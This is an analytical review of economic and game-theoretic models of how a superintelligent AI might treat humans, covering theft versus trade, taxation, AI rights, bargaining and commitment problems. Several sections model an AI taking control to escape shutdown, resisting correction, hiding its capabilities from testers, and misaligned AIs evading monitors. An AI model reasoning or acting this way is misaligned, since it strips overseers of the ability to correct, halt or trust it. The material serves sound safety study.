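A party that can't lose a fight may still do badly by taking what it wants, because its victims can move away or stop producing. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that a superintelligence that cares nothing for people might still stop short of ruining them. (Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is not the Thompson who commented on Restrepo's model.) The AI in his example makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He works through four games, each meant to put people in a weaker position than the last.

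### Punishment and flight

In the first game, the AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it by taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty, such as a fine, a cap on its compute or the loss of internet access. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. It therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft, which they will do only if punishing lowers their payoff less than putting up with the theft. For example, if putting up with a theft lowers people's payoff by 10, the AI buys the zinc when punishing would lower their payoff by 4 but steals it when punishing would lower their payoff by 12.

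Thompson assumes that people notice every theft and know who did it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is limited evidence that people can sometimes do this today, since we know roughly how many of OpenAI's agents joined in. But nobody can count the violations that go unnoticed, so we can learn little about the detection rate from one discovered attack, and even less about punishment. The agents had no money to pay fines, and switching some agents off deters others only if good behaviour would have kept them running.

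In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control neighbouring areas. In each period of this endlessly repeated game, the AI can buy the zinc, steal all of it or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. People then stay, attempt a punishment that can't work, or move part of their production to a rival. If the AI ever takes everything, they move for good, and it gets less in every later period. The AI never buys zinc, because skimming gets it more. It skims if it is patient and otherwise steals everything.

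Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if some rival would take less from them. He assumes one would, and suggests that it might need less zinc or be kinder. If the AIs collude, people have no better option.

### Taxing people instead of looting them

The third game covers that situation. People can neither punish the AI nor leave, and Thompson gives them no moves. In each period, the AI can buy the zinc, take all of it, or tax people while leaving them enough reason to produce. Thompson borrows the tax option from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a settled ruler has a stake in the prosperity of the people he robs because he plans to keep robbing them.

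Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year once people have little reason to work, and T the yearly tax. Let d be the value to the AI today of a ton of zinc next year, so that a patient AI has a d close to 1. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − d), and looting is worth S + ds/(1 − d). The AI prefers to tax if

d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose people make 100 tons of zinc a year and the AI could tax them 40. If it looted all 100, they would make only 20 tons a year afterwards, and it would take those too. Taxing is at least as good for the AI as looting if d is at least 60/80, or 0.75. An AI with a d of 0.9 values taxing at 400 tons and looting at 280. With a d of 0.5, it values taxing at 80 tons and looting at 120, so it loots. Buying the zinc is never its best choice, because in Thompson's ranking buying is worth less to the AI than even taking the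 20 tons.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It would therefore govern as a "rational autocrat" and might accept limits on its power, such as a fixed tax rate, to encourage people to produce more. He admits that the same reasoning applies to a slave owner, who provides food, medicine and education only as far as they raise output. People who produce nothing, such as the very old, get no protection from this reasoning.

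### Payment in advance

In the fourth game, the AI has only one chance to take anything. This could happen if many AIs had a weak claim to the same zinc, so that none of them would benefit from leaving some for later. People move first and can produce either a large surplus or only what they need for themselves.

In Thompson's game, people choose whether to produce a surplus that an AI could steal. If they produce one, the AI steals it. If they don't, they have hardly anything to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay now for zinc that they will make later. Once paid, they deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. Thompson adapted the game from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, where traders and the people who might have robbed them did business on credit.

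The AI pays in advance if the zinc will be worth enough to it after the wait. If a trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people leaves it with 40, it pays as long as it values goods received after the wait at no less than 0.8 of what the same goods are worth to it now. Otherwise, the AI leaves people alone and they live at subsistence.

Thompson describes people as worse off in the fourth game than under the settled ruler in the third, but his payoffs imply the opposite when the AI is patient. People sell their zinc in the fourth game, while in the third they give it up for nothing. They do better in the fourth because Thompson assumes they can withhold output there but not in the third.

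He also changes how much the AI gains from theft. In the second and third games, the AI gains more by stealing what people produce after they have been robbed or have partly fled than it would by trading. In the fourth, stealing from people who produce only for themselves is worth less than trading with them or ignoring them. If the earlier ranking still held, the AI would take what they had. Withholding output therefore protects people who own almost nothing else worth stealing. It would not protect people who own a zinc mine, because the AI could take the mine even if they refused to work it.

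### If the AI can replace the producers

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But he assumes that the AI keeps wanting what people produce and has no easier way to get it.

He uses comparative advantage to defend this premise in a footnote, arguing that the AI's computing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering than in making zinc. This argument leaves out the land and energy that people use, and the possibility of building more machines.

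Suppose that the AI in the numerical example can install robots in the mines for a one-off cost worth 200 tons of zinc. After running costs, they produce 50 tons a year, only 10 more than the tax. The table gives the value of each policy to the AI, in tons:

| Value today of a ton next year | Tax people | Take everything, then whatever people still make | Take everything and install robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
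| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | −50 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 350 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 480 | 850 |

The most impatient AI loots, the AI in the middle row taxes, and the most patient AI gets rid of the producers. When d is above about 0.93, the extra 10 tons a year are worth the cost of the robots. If the robots cost only 100 tons, the threshold falls to 0.8. A patient AI can therefore cause the worst outcome, because patience makes it look after whatever will produce the most in the long run, which may not be people.

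An AI that has no use for human output also has less reason to tax or enslave anyone. Thompson writes near the end of his paper that a self-sufficient AI would have "little reason to steal". That holds for goods and labour, but not for the places where people live. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superintelligence has no use for anything people make but still takes their sunlight. Indifference is more reassuring if the AI has easier sites elsewhere, because then even slight difficulty in removing people could be enough to make it leave them alone.

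Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might still do great harm as a side effect, such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But their willingness to pay helps only if they have something the AI wants, which is least likely when the AI is self-sufficient.

### Property and contracts for AIs

In three of Thompson's four games, the AI is already too strong for the law to constrain. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an earlier stage, when AIs are roughly as capable as people and either side might win a conflict. They argue that current law pushes the two sides towards conflict.

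An AI today is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, and if it resists, governments will side with the company. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game played once, in which "attacking" an AI includes switching it off or retraining it:

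| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for some compute to use as it likes, and a court can enforce a deal of that size. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that broke it and won would leave no court to enforce it. A right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either, because people would gain nothing by honouring it and the AI would have little reason to trust it.

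In the paper's model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking. The rights also give an AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties could start to deter it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a forum post about an earlier version of the paper, Barnett (2024) wrote that it matched many of his thoughts about AI governance.

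Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. So shared economic interests can matter even between hostile groups. But neither side in these cases could copy its own workers or cheaply replace the other side's.

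### What repeated trade leaves out

The total of 5,001 gives the last deal the same weight as the first. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more deals were needed. This is wrong if the discount is large enough. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Trade can beat the 5,000 from an attack only if the discount is below 0.06% a deal. With one deal a day, a party could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still gain more from trade. With one deal a month, the limit is less than 1% a year.

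The prize for attacking also stays at 5,000 however long the two sides have been trading. But trade would make people richer, so there would be more to seize, and the AI might have become stronger.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the two sides could still attack each other even with the new rights. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting, so each side needs enough trust in the other to cooperate. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, cooperating is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think that a change in the law could create some of this trust by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

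They respond to the worry that rights would let AIs build up power by arguing that, without rights, AIs of this kind would attack anyway, so in most cases rights would at worst delay the conflict. This holds only if the first game describes the situation correctly. They note that the situation might instead resemble other games, in which attacking isn't always the best choice, and then granting rights could create a danger that people would otherwise have avoided. A delay also favours whichever side grows faster. They would therefore make the rights conditional on an AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and wouldn't give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

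Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain every AI. If an AI needs nothing from people and risks nothing by attacking them, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect this only of extraordinarily powerful systems. Like Noah Smith, whom they cite, they think that a chip shortage could keep people useful to AI, but that an AI short of energy would rather let people starve and keep the energy for itself.

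An AI can also be dangerous without meeting either half of Salib and Goldstein's description. The AI that gained $0.53 a day from hiring the gardener still had reason to take the land. Their conditions ensure that trade has some value, but not that it is worth more than an attack.

### When patience leads to takeover

In Salib and Goldstein's model, as in Thompson's, patience makes peace more attractive. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds the opposite. His AI earns 1 in each period that it runs, and people may switch it off for good in any period with probability p. It can end this risk by taking control, which always succeeds, costs C and uses up one period's earnings. With d again measuring patience,

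value of staying under human control = 1/(1 − d(1 − p))

value of taking control = d/(1 − d) − C

For an AI with a discount factor d of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown in each period, staying under control is worth 50.25 and taking control is worth 99 minus the cost of doing so. It therefore takes control if that cost is below 48.75. With a d of 0.9 and a 10% risk, it takes control if the cost is below 3.74. With a d of 0.5, it never takes control, even if the risk of shutdown is 50% in each period.

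Saklakov adds that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, people who understood this would try to switch it off first, so peace would not be stable. Only an AI that would be worse off after a takeover can be left running safely. In his model, alignment achieves this by making harm to people an enormous loss for the AI.

The two models disagree about patience because they put different things at stake. Thompson's patient AI protects its future income from people. Saklakov's AI earns the same with or without people, so all they can do for its future is end it. Adding trade to Saklakov's model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a takeover costs nothing up front, but the AI permanently loses whatever part of its income depends on people. With a d of 0.99, peace pays if that part is at least as large as the following:

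| Risk of shutdown in each period | Share of the AI's income that must depend on people |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | None |

In the bottom row, the risk of shutdown is so small that removing it isn't worth losing the one period's earnings that a takeover uses up. Trade alone can prevent a takeover only if the AI faces little risk from people or depends on them heavily. These results also depend heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. At a 1% risk of shutdown, an AI that would lose everything if it failed would need at least a 51% chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside.

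In Thompson's first game, the AI can avoid the penalty by trading. The risk in Saklakov's model is the same however well the AI behaves, so it is not a punishment. People who want to deter an AI therefore need to be able to switch it off and to make a believable promise not to do so without cause. Companies that routinely replace old models will find it difficult to make that promise believable.

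The models also imply different designs for AI. Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted could backfire, because a short-sighted AI loots. In Saklakov's model, short-sightedness keeps the AI peaceful. Both can be right at different stages. While people can still switch an AI off, a short-sighted one has less reason to fight for its future. Once they can't, a far-sighted AI is better for people if it still needs what they produce, and worse if it can replace them.

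### Law among the AIs

Robin Hanson's case for peace doesn't require people to be useful. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Hanson argued that if robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a vast, rich economy. On this view, whether AIs obey the law matters more than whether they share human values.

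AIs that trade with one another would need some rules about property, and robbing people might make those rules less reliable for everyone. Salib and Goldstein cite an example from Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants couldn't get their money back and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

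However, AIs could keep strict rules among themselves and leave people out. In the United States, settlers could rely on their own titles to former Native land because the law treated settlers and Native people as separate groups. AIs could easily draw a similar line, since no AI would need to worry about being mistaken for a human.

The Portuguese case turned out differently because other people had claims on the merchants' wealth, so the Inquisition's seizures hurt lenders it had never accused. Human property might be safer for the same reason if AIs had lent against it or owned shares in the same companies as people, because an AI that took it would also be taking from other AIs.

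## How bargaining power sets the weaker party's share

An AI that has decided not to attack people still has to settle terms with them. Those terms can leave people worse off than they were before the AI existed, even if both sides agree to them voluntarily.

### What Nash bargaining guarantees

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting which bargain two parties will strike. The rule picks the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. A party's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus its disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal. If the parties are dividing money and value every dollar equally, each gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus, which is what remains after each party receives its disagreement point. In a later version of the rule, a party with more bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient, gets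 more than half the surplus.

Suppose a gardener can produce $10 a day alone, an AI can produce $90 a day alone, and together they can produce $120. The surplus is $20, and splitting it evenly gives the gardener $20 and the AI $100. Now suppose the AI could divert the stream that waters the garden, at no cost to itself, leaving the gardener with $2 a day. Even if the AI never does this, its ability to do so lowers the gardener's disagreement point to $2 and raises the surplus to $28, so an even split now gives the gardener only $16.

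| What the AI can do if talks fail | Gardener's income if they split the surplus evenly | Gardener's income if the AI gets 90% of the surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk away | $20 | $12 |
| Walk away and divert the stream | $16 | $4.80 |

In the bottom right cell, the gardener earns $4.80, less than half of what the garden yielded before the AI arrived. The gardener still signs because the alternative is $2, and together they still produce the full $120.

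An even split can also leave the gardener below $10 if there is little to gain from working together. If the gardener adds nothing to the AI's output, they produce $100 together, and the gardener gets $6. The gardener is in effect paying the AI $4 a day to leave the stream alone.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners "mutualism", and Mohseni asks when the relationship between people and AI could meet that definition. People benefit if they do better than the pre-AI baseline, and the AI benefits if it does better than it would with all the world's resources and no people.

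The two sides divide one unit of resources. The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| x | People's share of the resources (the AI gets the rest) |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands, which was 1 before AI |
| κ | The AI's capability, or how much it achieves towards its own goal per unit of resources |
| θ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people's help |
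| x̄ | The working share, which people need to keep human labour and institutions going |
| x_h | The restoring share, which makes people as well off as they were before AI |
| α | The weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
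| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

The payoffs are

human welfare = 1 − e^(−sx)

AI's output = κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄, and θκ(1 − x) otherwise

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × AI's output + α × human welfare

Before AI, people had all the resources (s = 1), so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, they can reach the same welfare with a tenth of the resources, so the restoring share is 0.10.

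### When people's work is enough

An AI that gives no weight to human welfare will leave people resources only to keep them working. With all the resources and no people, it produces θκ. If it leaves people a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is less than 1 − θ. People need more than x_h to be better off than before. Mohseni proves that a division can therefore benefit both sides only if

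θ < 1 − (the larger of x̄ and x_h)

With a working share of 0.05 and a restoring share of 0.10, exchange fails once independence reaches 0.90. An AI with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.80 produces 80 alone and 85 if it leaves people 15% of the resources, so both sides gain. If its independence is 0.95, it produces 95 alone and would never give people more than 5%, half of what they need.

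Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a large enough share to meet their needs. People who have a comparative advantage in something can add to the AI's output, so θ is below 1. But in the second case they add 5% and need 10%. Competition between AIs can't close the gap, because rival AIs will bid people's share up to 1 − θ and no further.

Capability appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so an AI can become a thousand times as capable without ending the exchange, as long as it still needs people as much as before. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both what AI can do and how far its labour, chips and power still depend on people. Thompson's more hopeful games, in which a patient AI spares people for their future output, also rely on this dependence.

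Even when the condition shows that a good bargain exists, people may not get it. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, people's welfare approaches either their disagreement point or the level the working share gives them, whichever is higher. With the numbers above, the working share gives them 62% of their pre-AI welfare. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half their pre-AI welfare, they get 62% in this limit, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

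Mohseni also describes a scenario in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together and people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before. A bargain that benefits both sides is possible until the AI is about 67% independent. But people become worse off than before once it is about 34% independent, because by then it can bargain for most of the gain.

He proves these results within the model, but he assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. That would happen if AI could do all human work and robots could run the chip supply chain, but it might not if new tasks for people keep appearing.

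Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, the structures that supply them with energy. Mohseni replies that these last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Domesticated animals survive on terms their owners set, and people hope for better terms from AI.

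### When people can only threaten

A fully independent AI gains nothing from people's work, so if it doesn't care about them, it will accept a bargain that restores their welfare only if it would lose more from conflict than it gives up in the bargain. If the restoring share is 0.10, the AI must stand to lose more than 10% of its potential output from conflict. If the AI is partly dependent on people's work, the leverage from that dependence adds to the leverage from conflict, and 1 − θ + γ must exceed x_h.

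Suppose people can destroy 15 units of output. An AI with a capability of 100 would lose 15% of what it could produce, enough to protect them. At a capability of 1,000, it would lose 1.5%. Mohseni assumes that people's ability to do damage grows more slowly than the AI's output, so this protection fades. That seems plausible for a fixed arsenal. But if people could always disable a fifth of the AI's data centres, the damage would grow with the AI's output, and γ wouldn't fall.

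Even when the threat works, the relationship isn't mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

### How much the AI would have to care

If people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on the weight the AI gives to their welfare. A fully independent AI that leaves them a tenth of the resources gives up κ × 0.10 of its own output to raise their welfare from zero to 0.63. It benefits from doing so only if

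α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ × 0.10

At a capability of 100, the AI gives up 10 units of output, so α must be above 10/10.63, or about 0.94. At a capability of 1,000, it gives up 100 units, so α must be above about 0.994. People need the same resources in both cases, but the more capable AI could produce ten times as much with them.

Mohseni proves that these are minimums under any bargaining rule, as long as each extra unit of resources adds no more to human welfare than the one before. An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care about people slightly more than the minimum, because it compares its own use of the last unit of resources with what that unit is worth to people, who benefit less from the last unit than from the first.

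| Capability | Minimum weight under any bargaining rule | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

These weights depend on the scale used to measure welfare. If human welfare ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the minimum weight at a capability of 100 would be 0.14, even though the AI would behave the same way. Mohseni claims only that the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows, which holds on any fixed scale.

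That claim depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit compared with what the unit is worth to people at the restoring share. The premise rests partly on the familiar argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. But an AI could always want more resources without wanting them more intensely as its abilities grow, and Mohseni acknowledges that this growing intensity is a further assumption.

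It makes a large difference. He ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameters, and about 42% of them required a weight of at least 0.9. When he assumed instead that the value of the AI's goal doesn't grow with capability, none did. (The percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.)

Economic growth could also reduce the share of resources people need. If capability rises from 100 to 1,000 and resources also become ten times as productive in human hands, people need only 1% of the resources, and the minimum weight stays at 0.94. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it could continue forever, because there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

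An AI with limited goals might leave people alone. If it can get everything it wants without using what they have, δ is zero and they keep their pre-AI welfare without any bargain. Mohseni agrees, so his argument that people end up worse off than before applies only to an AI that wants the resources they use. Such an AI doesn't need to attack people to get those resources if it can outbid them, as in the village.

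People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with even a modest goal has a reason to resist correction. In an extension of the model, an AI with all the bargaining power accepts correction only if it gives enough weight to human welfare, and the required weight is greater when correction is more likely to work. In that case, some alignment is necessary even if the AI's goals are limited.

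### Why a growing party can't promise to keep today's terms

People are still stronger than AI in most respects, so they might try to secure good terms now and hold AI to them later. Political scientists have studied how hard it is to hold a country to terms as it grows stronger. In an influential 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon pointed out that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be a settlement both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a country growing stronger can't bind itself to honour it.

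Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this leads to war. Suppose people and AIs divide 100 units of output a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of them and give the rest to the winner. People now have a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth an average of 56 a year to them and 24 to the AIs. The AIs' chance of winning is about to rise from 30%:

| AIs' later chance of winning | Least the AIs will accept later | Most people can keep in peace |
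| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 32 | 68 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 60% | 48 | 52 |
| 90% | 72 | 28 |

In the bottom two rows, people do better by fighting immediately, assuming they are patient enough that the years before the shift hardly count. A permanent split of 60 to 40 would be better for both sides than an immediate war. But once the AIs have a 60% chance of winning, they can expect 48 from war and won't settle for 40. People can see this in advance, so they have no reason to believe a promise to accept 40. In this example, peace breaks down if the AIs' chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points. In general, it breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the surplus from avoiding war.

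The AIs could try to compensate people by letting them have everything until the shift happens. Suppose people value each year 5% less than the year before. Two years of having everything would make up for a later drop to 52, but a drop to 28 would take ten years. Fast changes in power are therefore the most dangerous, because they leave little time for compensation.

The weaker side in these models fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, as Fearon puts it, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon argues that this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

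In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the theory to AI with roughly human-level power. He expects unusually large and sudden shifts in power, because AI improves as developers use more data and compute, sometimes gains abilities abruptly, and may eventually improve itself. He leaves out far more powerful systems, since a party that can win while losing almost nothing has little reason to bargain.

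Goldstein also thinks some disputes would be especially hard to settle because any concession changes the balance of power. For example, AIs would become stronger if people let them improve themselves and weaker if they accepted an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AIs.

But the two sides may avoid war if power shifts in small steps. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which two countries bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, they never fight. The rising country keeps demanding a little more, each time as much as the other will give up rather than fight. In total, the declining country does no better than if it had fought at the start. An agreement that let AIs improve themselves gradually might likewise keep the peace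 but leave humans no better off than if they had fought at the start.

### What could make the promise credible

A rising party can give up or limit the sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that when a European power gained territory, the others expected it to allow them compensating gains so that nobody had a reason to attack. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests similar commitments, either not to become much stronger or to compensate the other side for its weaker position. Goldstein proposes capping growth in AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. With a cap, people don't have to trust an AI's promise about what it will do when it is stronger, but they must be able to tell whether it is keeping to the cap.

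Laws could also bind a stronger AI, if something enforced them. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. People would depend on how much the enforcing AI cares about them, and a built-in constraint is a form of alignment, so he thinks law moves the alignment problem to the enforcer without removing it. He recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt AI's progress, because later ones will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

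For people, stopping AI development might be the equivalent of a preventive war. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. After the first, people can halt and keep their current bargain, or continue and bargain with a more capable AI. They halt if they expect to do worse later, even when some later division would benefit both sides. A binding promise of such a division would prevent this waste.

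In his numerical example, a moderately caring AI can make people more reluctant to continue than an indifferent one. They wastefully halt in 65% of the cases he tried if the AI puts no weight on their welfare, but in 86% if the weight is 0.8, because the AI then treats them so well in the first period that they have more to lose. The figure falls to 43% at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

The threat to halt also gives AIs a reason to hide their abilities. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to an AI and tests catch 60% of attempts to hide. Hiding is then worth 40 on average, so the AI will hide if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 40. Mohseni proves that when this holds, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs aren't too common, all highly capable AIs will hide their capability, including aligned ones. Hiding therefore doesn't show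 that an AI is misaligned. He concludes that a decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone.

### When AIs compete with one another

An AI that shares resources with people keeps less for itself. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, versions that share nothing will spread unless something holds them back. Mohseni counts any loss to these versions as a sanction, including customers leaving or developers retiring the model.

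Suppose aligned AIs give people 10% of their resources and misaligned AIs give nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, misaligned AIs lose 15% on average. That is more than aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors catch only a quarter, misaligned AIs lose just 7.5% on average and eventually take over.

Using AIs as monitors adds a further risk because some of the monitors may be misaligned. If monitors come from the same population and only aligned ones report violations, the detection rate falls as misaligned versions spread. With a starting detection rate of 50%, misaligned versions die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

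One generous AI wouldn't be enough to protect people either. Its gifts also satisfy any other AIs that care about people, so those AIs have less reason to give. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, it grows at the expense of the generous ones until people's share falls to the restoring share or below.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that an AI spreads faster when it keeps more resources. At present, developers decide which models to copy, and they can choose well-behaved ones even if others would accumulate more resources. Mohseni treats this choice as a sanction, and it lasts only as long as developers can tell the models apart and still control copying.

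### Which people keep their leverage

An AI may need human help without needing any particular group of people. Suppose two towns can each supply workers for the AI's power stations, and it needs only one. If one town asks for more than its disagreement point (what it would have without a deal), the other can undercut it, so the town that gets the contract ends up no better off. Mohseni proves that this happens no matter how much the AI needs the work. The AI's dependence on people protects a group only if the AI can't get the same thing from someone else, for example because all the suppliers bargain together.

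Governments could keep leverage over AI by controlling chips and data centres, but the leverage would belong to whoever held that control. In an example Mohseni calculates, 5% of people control what the AI depends on. Until the AI is 92% independent, they stay above their pre-AI baseline even if it gives human welfare no weight. For everyone else to stay above theirs, the AI must give human welfare a weight of 0.81 when it is half independent and 0.96 when it is 90% independent.

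The gap in this example comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power than the 5% and more to lose from a conflict. If they matched the 5% on both, they would not need a half-independent AI to care about them. Otherwise, they may have to rely on the people who control the chips to share what they get.
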